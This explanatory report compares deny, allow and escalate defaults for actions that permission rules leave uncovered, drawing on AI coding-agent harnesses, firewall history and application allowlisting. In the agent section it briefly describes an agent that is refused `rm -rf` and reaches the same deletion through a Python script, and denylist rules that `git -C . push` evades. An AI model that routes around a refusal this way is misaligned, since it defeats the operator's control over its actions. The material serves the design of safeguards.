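# How Often AI Agents Take Actions Their Rules Do Not Cover, and Which Defaults Work

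## What happens when no rule covers an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, fetch web pages or send messages. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. Whoever runs an agent usually limits these calls with an allowlist of permitted actions, a denylist of forbidden ones, or both. These lists never cover everything, partly because a command line accepts an unlimited number of different commands. A permission system therefore also needs a default, which determines how it handles calls that no rule covers.

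For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the software layer that turns a language model into a coding agent, and used it to compare ways of planning and managing memory. Its short rule set shows the problem. Before a tool call runs, a permission layer sorts it into allow, ask or deny. The layer allows thirteen read-only shell commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `git status`. It denies six destructive ones: `rm -rf`, `sudo`, `git push`, `git reset --hard`, and the commands that change permissions or ownership across a whole folder. Everything else goes to an approval step.

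`git status`, which lists changed files, runs at once, but `git push`, which sends changes to a shared repository, gets an error. `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests, waits for approval. The tool description given to the model recommends using the shell for commands like this and names `pytest`, `ruff`, `mypy` and `npm test`, but none of the four is on either list.

None of these rules allows or forbids `pytest`, so it is an unclassified action. A system can deny such an action, allow it, or escalate it by holding it until a human or model reviewer decides. Fan and colleagues chose to escalate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers all three defaults as settings. One mode escalates to the user, another to a second model, a third denies anything that would otherwise need approval, and a fourth allows nearly everything. Escalation needs a reviewer to respond, so when Claude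 Code runs unattended in the mode that escalates to the user, it denies calls that need approval unless the operator has supplied a rule or a program to approve them.

### What the rules name

The unclassified share is the fraction of all actions that the rules leave to the default. It means little unless the reader knows what was counted. On a benchmark of software repairs, the four models that Fan and colleagues tested averaged between 55 and 98 tool calls per task in the standard set-up. If one call in a hundred is unclassified, and such calls occur independently, a task of 58 calls has a 44 percent chance of containing at least one. An agent that denies unclassified calls by default would then be refused at least once in nearly half of such tasks, although the rules cover 99 percent of its actions.

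The share of actions that no rule covers also depends on how the rules identify actions. A rule can identify an action by its program, full command, file path, network address or effect, and an action covered by one kind of rule may not be covered by another. Most of the examples below follow the rule syntax that Anthropic documents for Claude Code.

| Unit | Example of a rule | What it covers and what it misses |
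|---|---|---|
| Program | Allow `git` | Every git command, including a push to a shared repository |
| Full command | Allow `npm test` | That exact command; a variant with an added option goes to the default |
| File path | Deny reading `.env` | The agent's own file tools and common file commands, but not a script that opens the file itself |
| Network address | Allow fetching from `example.com` | That host, but not `api.example.com`, and not a download made through the shell |
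| Effect | Forbid destroying files that existed before the session | Any command with that effect, provided that somebody can recognise it |

Broad rules leave a smaller share of actions uncovered, but they give up control over what the agent does. The extreme case is a rule that allows `python`. A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so an agent with this one permission can do most of its work, and most conceivable damage, without ever triggering the default. For this reason, Anthropic's Claude Code suspends allow rules for interpreters such as Python when a user switches to the mode in which a second model reviews actions, but keeps narrow rules such as `npm test`. Narrow rules also give up some control, because a test command runs whatever code is in the test files, and the agent may have just written those files.

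Narrow rules have the opposite fault of missing commands they were meant to cover. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing `curl`, a download program, for addresses on GitHub fails to match if the command puts an option before the address or uses `https` where the rule has `http`. Harmless downloads then go unclassified. Denylists have the same problem. A rule against `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, so the default determines whether it runs.

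Rules about effects come closest to what people care about, but text matching cannot apply them. A sandbox can enforce some of them by restricting access to files, network and privileges, whatever the command looks like. Others, such as "do not destroy earlier work", need a reviewer to judge each command, which explicit rules were supposed to make unnecessary. A low share of unclassified actions is therefore a poor measure of a rule set unless one also knows how broad its rules are.

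### The case for refusing

The standard default in computer security is to deny access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this principle fail-safe defaults and credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. It is one of their eight design principles for protecting stored information, and they state it this way: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

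They give two reasons for denying by default. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and it is safer if those stay closed. Second, mistakes are easier to find under a deny default. If a mechanism that grants permission has a flaw, it tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, so the flaw gets fixed. Under an allow default, a flaw in the mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, and this can go unnoticed for years because normal use may never reveal it.

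The argument also applies to agents, but it is weaker there because it relies on a person noticing the refusal. When Fan and colleagues' software refuses a command, the model gets an error message and the run continues, so the owner may see only a task that took longer or ended badly.

Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Under another of their principles, psychological acceptability, protection should be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. A deny default that stops a lot of harmless work works against that principle, because it gives users a reason to switch the protection off if they can. How much harmless work it stops is an empirical question that the principle of fail-safe defaults does not address.

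### What each default costs

A small cost model puts lost work and harm on the same scale. Take one unclassified action and let:

- p be the chance that it is harmful
- H be the harm if it is harmful and runs
- B be the value lost if it is harmless and the system refuses it
- c be the cost of one review
- r be the catch rate, the fraction of harmful actions that the reviewer stops
- f be the false-denial rate, the fraction of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses

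The expected cost of each default is then:

- Allow: pH
- Deny: (1 − p)B
- Escalate: c + p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)fB

Allowing an action that no rule covers has a downside only when the action is harmful, and denying it has one only when the action is harmless. Escalating always requires a review, and the reviewer can still allow a harmful action (a missed harm) or deny a harmless one (a false denial).

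This example uses invented numbers to compare the three. Suppose one unclassified action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), a harmless action has a value of 1 (B = 1), and each review subtracts a fifth of that value (c = 0.2). The reviewer stops 80 percent of harmful actions (r = 0.8) and wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless ones (f = 0.01).

| Harm if it goes wrong (H) | Allow | Escalate | Deny | Cheapest |
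|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.00 | Escalate |
| 5,000 | 5.00 | 1.21 | 1.00 | Deny |

In the middle row, the 0.31 consists of 0.20 for the review, 0.10 for harm that the reviewer misses and 0.01 for harmless work that the reviewer refuses. As H grows, only the missed harm grows, and at 5,000 it alone equals the total for refusing everything. With these numbers, allowing gives the lowest total up to an H of about 262, escalating does from there to about 3,945, and denying does beyond that. The same agent with the same rules can reasonably have different defaults on a disposable test machine and on a company's live database.

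Escalation needs a reviewer who can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Together, the three formulas imply that escalating is the best option at some level of harm only if c is less than (1 − p)B(r − f). Here that limit is 0.79. If a reviewer refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often, r equals f, and escalating is never the best option, however small c is. The catch rate, r, is also the number a designer most needs to measure rather than guess. At H = 500, escalating is worse than allowing once r drops below 0.42.

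Better rules can also change which default works best, because they change which actions are left unclassified. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unclassified actions, one of them harmful, and H is 500. Escalating all of them is the best default, with a total loss of about 310. If the owner then adds 900 of the harmless actions to the allowlist, the chance of harm among the remaining 100 rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Denying becomes the best default, with a loss of 0.99 per action compared with 1.21 for escalating, and the total loss falls to 99. Denying unclassified actions does less damage when the allowlist fits the work well, and much of the disagreement about defaults is about how well an allowlist can fit.

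This way of weighing acting against asking goes back at least to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which applied it to a Microsoft calendar assistant. The program read an incoming email, estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. It asked when the estimate fell between two thresholds, which came from comparing the expected utilities of the options. The formulas above have the same structure. At H = 500, expected loss is lowest if an action is allowed when its chance of harm is below about one in 1,900, denied when it is above about one in 130, and escalated in between.

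Applying such thresholds requires an estimate of p for the action at hand, and language models don't estimate it reliably. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) treat every tool call as an implicit decision not to ask for help. In their model, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. The model has no option to deny and assumes that the human reviewer makes no mistakes. They gave eight language models decisions with known human answers, such as loan applications and hotel bookings that guests might cancel, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The stated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53 percent to a fitted value above 100 percent, and neither size nor model family predicted it. Training one small model to write out the expected cost made its choices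 almost perfect. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, that model made one up and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and whether a reviewer is worth using can depend on whether those mistakes are counted equally or weighted by severity. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an automatic classifier should hand a case to a person, proves that handing cases over raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the machine. The reviewer in the worked example fails that test, being right 99.0 percent of the time, while allowing everything is right 99.9 percent of the time. Weighting by severity favors the reviewer despite about ten times as many mistakes, because nearly all of them are refusals with a weight of 1, while each mistake of an allow default has a weight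 of 500.

### Refusals that do not end the matter, and reviewers who tire

The model evaluates each action separately and treats a refusal as final, but agents keep going after one. Fan and colleagues told their agent to fix the input after an error and not to repeat the same call. An agent that follows these instructions may find a harmless way to finish the job, in which case the loss from refusing is less than B. It may also reach the forbidden result by another route, for example by using a Python script to delete a folder after `rm -rf` is refused. The formula for denying sets the loss from refusing a harmful action at zero, which is too low whenever such a route is open.

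Harm can also build up across actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the expected harm of an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because errors carry over from one step to the next. When harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the best policy in that model is still to review about a fifth of actions, whereas under the single-action formula it would be to review none. These figures are illustrative and do not come from data.

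One review can also make later reviews unnecessary, which favors asking. When Claude Code asks whether it may run `npm test`, the user can answer yes and save a rule for that command, which the software then applies in later sessions in the same repository. This helps only if the rule is sound, and a user in a hurry may save one that is too broad.

The most serious omission is that r and f do not change with the number of actions the reviewer sees. People who face many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse. Sending every action to this reviewer let more danger through than sending only some of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline, and no human reviewers took part. But if real reviewers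 behave at all like this, the catch rate depends on the unclassified share, so an owner needs to know how many actions the rules leave uncovered before choosing to escalate them.

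## Firewalls: refusing network traffic that no rule allows

A firewall sits between two networks, usually an organisation's network and the internet, and controls which traffic may cross. Administrators have used firewalls since the late 1980s, and many of them chose to refuse any traffic that no rule allows. Their experience shows the drawbacks of that default and how users and software developers respond when their traffic is refused.

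### How a packet filter reads its rules

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet has a header that gives the sender's and receiver's addresses and names a transport protocol, almost always TCP or UDP. TCP sets up a connection and checks that everything arrives, while UDP sends separate messages without checking. The header also gives a port number for each end, which by convention shows what service the packet is for. For example, mail servers listen on port 25, and web servers listen on port 443 for encrypted pages.

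A packet filter, the simplest kind of firewall, reads only these header fields. It compares each packet with a list of rules from top to bottom and applies the first rule that matches. The five rules below condense a longer sample list from Bellovin's lecture *Firewalls* (2020).

| Rule | Action | Protocol | From | To | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block | TCP | A known spammer | Mail server | 25 |
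| 2 | Allow | TCP | Anywhere | Mail server | 25 |
| 3 | Allow | TCP | Anywhere | Web server | 443 |
| 4 | Allow | TCP | Inside | Anywhere | 443 |
| 5 | Block | Any | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any |

A message from the spammer matches rule 1, so the firewall blocks it. If the administrator swapped rules 1 and 2, the same message would match the general permission first and get in. An outsider who tries to reach the web server through Telnet, an old remote-login service on port 23, matches none of the first four rules, so the firewall refuses the attempt under rule 5. Rule 5 states the default explicitly. *Firewall Gateways* (Cheswick and Bellovin, 1994) describes filters that apply this default even if the administrator leaves rule 5 out.

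A firewall must let in a web page that somebody inside has requested, but the table has no rule for replies, and rule 5, taken literally, would block the page. Early filters looked for a marker that nearly all TCP packets carry but the one that opens a connection does not. They admitted packets with the marker and let only inside machines send packets without it. UDP has no such marker, so a filter could not tell replies from an attack. Cheswick and Bellovin therefore advised administrators to block almost all outgoing UDP, although the requests themselves were harmless. Ingham and Forrest explain in *Network Firewalls* that later firewalls keep a record of open connections and admit the reply to a UDP request for a short time. Administrators kept blocking UDP after the technical reason for it was gone, which affected a new protocol two decades later.

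### Two stances after the Morris worm

The early internet was a cooperative research project in which guest accounts and remote access were normal. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread widely across it. Darmohray (2005) recalls in *firewalls and fairy tales* that professional meetings before the worm dealt with making machines easier to run and more reliable, and afterwards with security as well. Firewalls were still unpopular, and people who gave talks about them had to defend the whole idea because many colleagues thought restricting access went against the spirit of the network. Ingham and Forrest doubt that the worm was decisive. They think growth would soon have ended the open community anyway, and point to other break-ins of the period, including one by German spies whom Clifford Stoll caught tampering with his system.

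A firewall needs a default for traffic that its rules do not cover. In *Thinking About Firewalls*, Ranum describes two. The stricter is "that which is not expressly permitted is prohibited", and the other permits whatever the rules do not prohibit. Ranum worked for a company that built firewalls of the stricter kind.

Ranum argues that under the permissive stance, the administrator must predict what users might do to weaken the firewall and prepare a defence against each possibility. He expected this to become an arms race between the administrator and the users. Under the strict stance, the administrator admits services one at a time, after considering the need and the risk. Ranum calls this more "fail safe" because it assumes that the administrator does not know which ports are safe or what holes a manufacturer's software contains. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about what designers overlook,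 and Ranum adds that users keep creating new risks that can be overlooked.

Sample rule lists in *Firewall Gateways* show how much an administrator must predict under the permissive stance. The list for a university has 22 rules and allows any TCP traffic that it does not mention. Twelve of the rules block particular risky services. One of these blocks NFS, a file-sharing service that was about to become available over TCP, and has the comment "TCP NFS is coming: exclude it", so the administrator had to know about the threat before it arrived. Cheswick and Bellovin thought that the university's filter would only slow an attacker down. The list for a small company has nine rules. Five admit specific inbound services such as mail, two let inside machines open TCP connections and get replies, and two refuse everything else, so the list would block a new inbound service without a new rule.

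They did not conclude that the university was wrong. Universities valued open access and had less money for equipment, while a large company might consider $30,000 of hardware a low price for protecting its secrets. In his 2020 lecture, Bellovin still describes the deny default as safer, but he says the decision depends on drawbacks and benefits that differ between organisations. One drawback is the risk that a service has flaws. He calls this risk in some sense unknowable, but suggests estimating it from the complexity of the service and the reputation of its developers. He also warns that nobody can enforce stronger security than an organisation's culture allows.

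### A new program for every protocol

The strictest early firewalls used application proxies. A proxy is a program that connects to an outside server on a user's behalf and passes on only the traffic it allows. Because it can interpret the service's protocol, it can check things that a packet filter cannot, such as who the user is or whether traffic on the mail port is really mail. Proxies therefore appealed to people who did not trust port numbers to identify traffic.

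Proxy firewalls also made new services harder to allow. An administrator can add a service to a packet filter by writing one line, but a proxy firewall needed a new program for each protocol. As Ingham and Forrest write, "if there is no proxy, there is no access". New protocols multiplied in the second half of the 1990s, and Darmohray describes the companies that sold proxy firewalls as constantly trying to catch up. Their customers could write the missing code themselves or annoy their users. Darmohray is recalling her experience as a practitioner and does not say how long users waited or how many services they went without.

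Even a supported service could be awkward to use. SOCKS, a proxy system that became publicly available in 1992, was almost invisible to users but required modified software on every computer that used it. The Firewall Toolkit, which Ranum developed while connecting the White House to the internet in 1994, needed no new software on users' computers. However, users had to log in to the proxy first and then type a second command to log in to an outside computer. Later proxies removed this extra step.

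Cheswick and Bellovin predicted in 1994 that, in practice, proxies would support only the most important services. They thought this might not be entirely bad, because programs that nobody runs can do no harm, but they accepted that it would make new technology harder to adopt. By 2005, according to Darmohray, the main commercial products combined packet filtering with some inspection of contents. Firewalls that refused any traffic they could not fully interpret had not kept up with what people wanted to do.

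### Moving to ports that are already open

Users sometimes got around the rules without asking permission. Darmohray tells of a university administrator who blocked a few dangerous services, including Telnet connections from outside. The students ran Telnet on other ports and published the new port numbers, each of which matched the last four digits of somebody's telephone extension. The outside connections still got through, because most of these ports were above 1023, a range that simple filters had to leave open so that replies could get in.

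The filter had worked as written, but its rules named port numbers, which are linked to services only by convention. The same weakness lets people carry forbidden traffic inside a permitted protocol, a practice called tunnelling. Cheswick and Bellovin considered unauthorised tunnels a management problem rather than a technical one, and suggested that an organisation that finds them should ask whether its restrictions are too severe.

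Developers did the same on a much larger scale. Most firewalls let web traffic through, so a new application was more likely to work if it looked like web traffic. Ingham and Forrest report that many new protocols ran on top of HTTP, the protocol of the web, including protocols for file sharing and for calling functions in a program on another machine. Designers also had the machine inside the firewall start the connection, because firewalls often restricted outgoing connections less. Some organisations responded by sending all web traffic through a proxy to regain control.

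A rule that allows web ports therefore came to permit far more than web pages. The share of packets that no rule covered may well have fallen, but administrators knew less about what they were allowing. This is the problem of broad rules again, except that the rule stayed the same and the traffic changed to fit it. Firewalls can try to inspect the contents of permitted traffic, but according to Bellovin's lecture, they rarely do this well.

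### How often networks refuse a new protocol

The best figures on how existing firewalls treat new kinds of traffic concern QUIC, a transport protocol that Google developed from about 2012 to make web pages and video load faster. *A QUIC Progress Report* (Huston, 2025) explains that firewalls and other network devices commonly drop packets whose transport protocol they do not recognise, which has effectively limited the internet to TCP and UDP. QUIC's designers therefore put it inside UDP packets sent to port 443 instead of creating a direct replacement for TCP.

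Some networks refused QUIC even in this form. Rule 4 in the table above covers only TCP, so it would not allow a browser's QUIC traffic. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley and colleagues, 2017) measured the problem in Google's video traffic in November 2016. Of the clients that tried to use QUIC, 95.3 percent succeeded, 4.4 percent could not use it at all, and 0.3 percent were on networks that appeared to slow it down. The researchers examined the failures by hand and found that the users were commonly on corporate networks, probably behind company firewalls.

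The 4.4 percent includes clients affected by something other than a deny default. Some paths could not carry packets of the required size, and some firewalls had an explicit rule against QUIC. The figure is also a share of clients, so it cannot be compared directly with a share of networks or connections. In 2022, the IETF, the internet's main standards body, published guidance for developers that cites studies in which 3 to 5 percent of networks blocked all UDP.

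More recent reports suggest that blocking remains uncommon. In a mailing-list discussion in September 2025, Matt Joras of Meta put the share of connection attempts on which QUIC was definitely blocked in the "low single digit percentages globally", mostly on networks already known for blocking it. Ian Swett, who works on QUIC at Google, agreed that QUIC was rarely blocked for the YouTube app. Both companies control the apps and the servers, so they can try QUIC every time and see when it fails.

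Outsiders have more trouble telling a blocked protocol from an unused one. On one day that Huston reports, 11 percent of Chrome clients and 45 percent of Safari clients did not use QUIC. Network blocking cannot explain the gap, which also appears within a single network. At the main internet provider in Macao, 85.2 percent of Safari clients did not use QUIC, compared with 7.4 percent of Chrome clients. Government policy may matter more in a few places. QUIC reached only about 15 percent of users in China, and slides from APNIC Labs (2025) describe signs of network-level blocking there and in Iran, where blocking seems to have started and stopped over several years.

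Refusing QUIC usually does little harm because the software falls back to TCP. A video still plays, perhaps with more interruptions. In Google's tests, QUIC reduced the time that desktop videos spent stalled by 18 percent on average. The reduction was 22.1 percent in India, where connections were slower and lost more data, and zero in South Korea, where they were fast and reliable. A company with a good office network probably lost very little by refusing QUIC.

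A fallback works only if the firewall blocks the traffic completely. In October 2016 Google changed one bit in the header of QUIC packets. As a result, one brand of firewall that had been blocking the protocol correctly began to let the first packets through and stop the rest. Because the connection had started successfully, the software did not switch to TCP, and users lost most of their traffic. Google reversed the change, and the manufacturer updated its firewalls over the following month.

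QUIC mostly carries ordinary web pages, but some administrators block it. In the 2025 discussion, Yaroslav Rosomakho listed mistakes, excessive caution and the limits of the filters themselves among the reasons. Many filters identify a website by reading its name as a connection opens. Some cannot do this with QUIC, so their operators block all of it. QUIC encrypts most of its control information, partly because its designers wanted to stop network devices from depending on details that might later change. As a result, some administrators must either allow traffic they cannot inspect or refuse it altogether.

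The failure rates are also low because Google designed the protocol to pass through firewalls. An entirely new transport protocol would have done much worse, which is why Google did not try one. Langley and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a protocol must work with existing devices before anyone can deploy it widely, but manufacturers adapt their devices only after wide deployment. Denying unknown traffic therefore also keeps developers from releasing or attempting some protocols, and counts of refused connections do not include these.

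### What administrators actually allowed

A deny default blocks only traffic that the rules leave out, so its value depends on how carefully administrators write the permissions above it. Companies guard their rule lists closely, and measurements are rare. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 rule lists from Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001, for twelve errors, such as allowing outsiders to reach Windows file sharing. Nine of the twelve appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80 percent had a rule that let any service in from outside to at least some destinations, so the default no longer blocked outside traffic to those destinations.

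In a second study, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), Wool checked 84 rule lists from 2003 to 2005, including 30 from Cisco firewalls, for 36 errors that could occur in either product. He found that 42 percent of the firewalls allowed inbound access to Microsoft networking services that worms had used to spread. More than 60 percent had at least one rule allowing any service to any destination. He argues that a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked the Blaster and Sapphire worms of 2003.

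These samples probably make firewalls look worse than they were. The lists came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, and Wool cofounded a company that sells auditing software. The data is also more than twenty years old. But Wool counted only violations of common guidelines, without knowing what each network needed, so he may have missed some dangerous permissions. Neither study counted harmless traffic that a firewall refused. They can show that strict defaults often had loose rules above them, but not whether the remaining refusals prevented more harm than they caused.

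Longer and more complicated lists had more errors. For a Check Point firewall, Wool's 2010 measure of complexity multiplies the number of rules by the number of network connections on the device, then adds the number of named machines and groups that the rules can refer to. The expected number of errors is roughly:

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with the sample's median values of 79 rules, 4 connections and 572 named objects has a complexity of 888, and the formula predicts that it will have about 14 of the 36 possible errors. Part of the relationship between complexity and errors is nearly automatic, because each extra rule is another chance to make an error that the existing rules don't already contain. Wool recommends putting a separate small firewall in front of a new part of the network instead of adding more rules to the main one.

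Complaints may explain why rule lists become too permissive as well as long. Saltzer and Schroeder saw complaints as an advantage of a deny default, but complaints also put pressure on administrators to add exceptions. A broad exception is the quickest to write and the least likely to bring another request from the same person, and users don't complain about having too much access. Bellovin recommends that each request for an exception include a reason and a risk analysis, and that administrators record who approved it and when to reconsider it.

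The 2004 study also contains a small natural experiment on factory settings. Earlier versions of Check Point's software came with three very broad permissions switched on. Version 4.1 came with them switched off and offered a setup assistant that avoided two further errors. The 8 firewalls with older versions averaged 9.63 errors, and the 29 with newer versions averaged 7.17. Wool had hoped the average would fall by up to five. He thinks it fell by less mainly because customers who upgraded kept their old rules, so the safer settings helped only those who started afresh. In the 2010 study, which left out errors controlled by factory settings, newer versions were no better than older ones.

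### Why inbound and outbound traffic got different defaults

Many organisations refused unknown incoming traffic and allowed unknown outgoing traffic. The small company's 1994 list already did this for TCP. The model from the previous section may explain why. Suppose that half of unclassified incoming connections are harmful, but only one in a thousand unclassified outgoing connections is (both numbers are invented). Refusing unclassified incoming connections is then worthwhile if the harm from one harmful connection exceeds the value of one legitimate connection, while for outgoing connections the harm must be more than 999 times that value.

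Few inbound connections are both legitimate and unexpected. An office computer usually initiates its own connections, and a firewall that tracks connections will admit the replies. Only a few machines, such as mail and web servers, need to accept connections from unknown computers, and the administrator generally knows which ones they are. The potential harm from admitting unexpected traffic was also high, because many computers were insecure as sold. Ingham and Forrest note that many copies of Windows 95 and 98 came with file sharing switched on, which several viruses exploited.

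Some routers refuse inbound traffic as a side effect of sharing one internet address among several machines. They keep a table of the connections those machines have opened, and when a packet arrives that matches no entry, they have nowhere to send it. Manufacturers later made the same default explicit. In 2004, Microsoft's Service Pack 2 for Windows XP switched on a firewall that refused unrequested inbound connections and did not filter outgoing ones. Similarly, a new security group in Amazon's cloud service, which is a set of firewall rules for rented machines, blocks all inbound traffic and allows all outbound traffic until the customer changes it.

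Outgoing traffic is harder to list in advance. Employees visit websites that no administrator has heard of, and most of those visits are harmless. Wool's 2004 article treats unrestricted internet access for people inside a company as typical. In his later sample, more than 80 percent of firewalls let over 256 internal addresses send mail directly to the outside, and more than 60 percent allowed outgoing peer-to-peer file sharing, which seldom had a business purpose. He counted both as errors. An infected computer can use such permissions to send spam or attack other networks, and a rule about inbound traffic will not stop it. An AI agent's web requests are also outbound, and some operators limit them to an allowlist of hosts.

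Some organisations did control outbound traffic tightly from the start, mainly to protect secrets. Fred Avolio, another early firewall developer, recalls in Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?* that AT&T "didn't want anything to get out". A firewall alone could not prevent leaks, because an employee could carry the data out on a disk.

Refusing inbound traffic by default has also become less effective. A firewall at the edge of a network works best when all traffic passes through it, the machines inside have similar needs and none of them is already compromised. Bellovin argues that none of these conditions holds for a large organisation today, with its many outside links and mobile devices. He still sees a use for small firewalls around single machines or departments. A web server may need to accept connections only on ports 80 and 443, and a networked printer only from people in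 the building, so an administrator can list nearly all the legitimate traffic and refuse the rest.

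## Application allowlisting: refusing programs nobody has approved

Application allowlisting, also called application control, applies a deny default to programs instead of network traffic. Software on each computer checks every program before it starts and blocks it unless a rule allows it. Traditional antivirus software instead blocks programs it recognises as malicious and lets all others run.

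The 2015 *Guide to Application Whitelisting* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes three ways of enforcing such rules, which differ in how they treat a program that is on neither the allowlist nor the denylist. One blocks it (deny), another asks the user or an administrator (escalate), and the third lets it run (allow). How many programs are left to the default depends partly on how the rules identify a program, because a rule may no longer match a program after its maker updates it.

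### How a rule identifies a program

The most exact method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, so a hash rule approves one version of one file, whatever its name or location. An update changes the hash, so the updated program is unclassified. A company that uses 100 programs, each updated monthly, would have to approve at least 1,200 new hashes a year, and probably more, because most programs consist of many files.

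NIST warns that when a list of hashes is out of date, new versions of a program may not run, and old versions with known security flaws can still run until somebody removes their hashes. Delays in updating the list most affect organisations that install security updates quickly, so a poorly maintained allowlist can slow down patching.

A publisher rule relies on digital signatures instead. A software company can sign its files so that a computer can check who made them and whether anybody has altered them. A rule that approves the company's signature keeps working after an update, unless the company changes its signing key. But it also approves old versions with known flaws and everything else the company signs. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency that gives cyber security advice, accepts publisher rules as a form of application control if they name the product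 as well as the company. Publisher rules cannot cover unsigned files, which were still common when NIST wrote its guide.

Path rules approve everything in a folder. Updated programs can still run if their new files go into the same folder, but so can malware saved there. NIST and ASD therefore accept path rules only if strict permissions control who can change the folder. ASD's sample rules for Windows allow programs in the two main system and program folders, except in several subfolders, such as those for temporary files and scheduled tasks. Under these rules, a program that a user saves to the desktop is unclassified.

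Administrators can also approve programs by how they were installed. If they name the company's update software as a trusted installer, every file it adds or changes joins the allowlist automatically. On Linux, the tool fapolicyd can trust whatever the system's package manager has installed. Only programs installed another way are left unclassified. However, an attacker who takes over the trusted installer can approve anything on every computer that relies on it.

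NIST and ASD both reject rules based on file names alone because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one.

Markowsky and White had both led work on Santa, an allowlisting program for Macs that Google developed. Their 2024 slides, *Santa Past, Present, And Future*, illustrate the difference with a made-up product. The product contains two programs, and its developer releases three versions. The number of rules needed to keep it running is roughly as follows.

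| What the rule identifies | Rules needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Up to 6 | Updates change the files |
| Program name tied to the developer | 2 | One rule covers all versions of a program |
| Signing certificate | 2 | The developer has a new certificate for the third version |
| Developer | 1 | The rule covers everything the developer signs |

Administrators can combine these types of rule. In another example, one rule allows every program from a developer and a narrower rule blocks that developer's cloud storage program. Unlike a packet filter, Santa gives narrower types of rule precedence over broader ones, so putting the rules in the wrong order cannot make the broader rule override the narrower one.

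A rule for a whole product is harder to write if the maker doesn't label its files consistently. Soska, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Application Identification from Billions of Files*, found no uniformity in how applications use files, how their makers sign them or how they number versions. This makes it difficult to group files into products, so an administrator who wants to approve "the accounting software" may need several types of rule and may still miss a component.

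### From inventory to enforcement

An organisation first has to decide which computers suit a deny default. A public kiosk that runs only a web browser is about the easiest case. NIST strongly recommends allowlisting for computers that face high risks and whose owners value security over flexibility. It considers allowlisting generally infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management. For ordinary office computers, which fall between these groups, it advises a risk assessment.

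Industrial control systems run machinery in places such as factories and power stations. Blocking a harmless program there could interrupt a process that must not stop, so B, the value lost in a false denial, can be very large. But unlike office computers, these systems run only a few specialised programs, and an administrator may be able to list them all, which leaves few harmless ones to block.

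Next, an administrator lists the programs to approve. They can start with a software maker's records of known good files and add the organisation's own programs, or scan a computer and approve what is on it. NIST says this computer should be freshly built, with an operating system that no user has touched. Scanning one already in use risks putting malware on the allowlist. For the same reason, administrators should check each machine for malware before installing the allowlisting software on it.

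Administrators then write the rules and try them on test machines. NIST suggests installing updates and altering program files by hand to see whether the allowlisting software reacts correctly. The software may be unsuitable if administrators have to switch it off to install security updates.

Administrators run the policy in audit mode before they block anything. Every program still starts, but the software logs those that are not on the list. The log measures how much of the organisation's own work the list does not cover, and it is the best available forecast of how much a deny default would interrupt people.

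The forecast depends on when and where the administrator collects the log. A month's log can miss a program that the finance department uses once a year. Audit mode also lets malware run and logs it alongside harmless unlisted programs, so an administrator who approves everything in the log would approve the malware too.

At this stage, the administrator decides what to do with each entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit finds 300 unlisted files. If 200 belong to a signed accounting package, one publisher rule covers them all, including most future versions. Another 70 might come from an internal tool that staff update through the company's own installer, so the administrator marks the installer as trusted. The administrator then examines the remaining 30 files one at a time and lets the default block any that are unnecessary. The two rules cover 90 percent of the unlisted files,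 but both approve files that nobody has looked at.

Exceptions can also apply to machines. An organisation may enforce the allowlist on high-risk computers and only monitor the others, or use different modes for different kinds of change on the same computer. NIST expects that some devices will have no suitable allowlisting product and recommends a formal waiver for them.

Enforcement begins on a small number of computers. Many of the problems found there will recur on other machines, so it helps to fix them before enforcement expands, and the help desk has time to learn what users will ask. NIST calls it a typical problem that users find the allowlisting software and disable it. Many products therefore run in a hidden mode, but users who cannot see what blocked a program may find it harder to ask for an exception. NIST also says that a usable product should tell users why it blocked something.

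During maintenance, the longest phase of allowlisting, administrators have to add new programs and versions, remove old ones and correct mistakes quickly. ASD advises checking the rules at least once a year and logging both allowed and blocked programs, with the time and the user's name. A blocked attempt can be the first sign of an intruder, so refusing unapproved programs by default helps with detection even when the refusal itself doesn't stop the attack.

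According to ASD's *Implementing application control* (2025), neither offering staff a portal of approved software nor checking a program's reputation online before it runs counts as application control. But NIST says that an organisation that controls which app store its phones use has effectively created an allowlist. The two positions are compatible if the store is the only way to install anything. A portal on an ordinary laptop gives people an approved option, but other programs can still run.

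### How common unknown programs are

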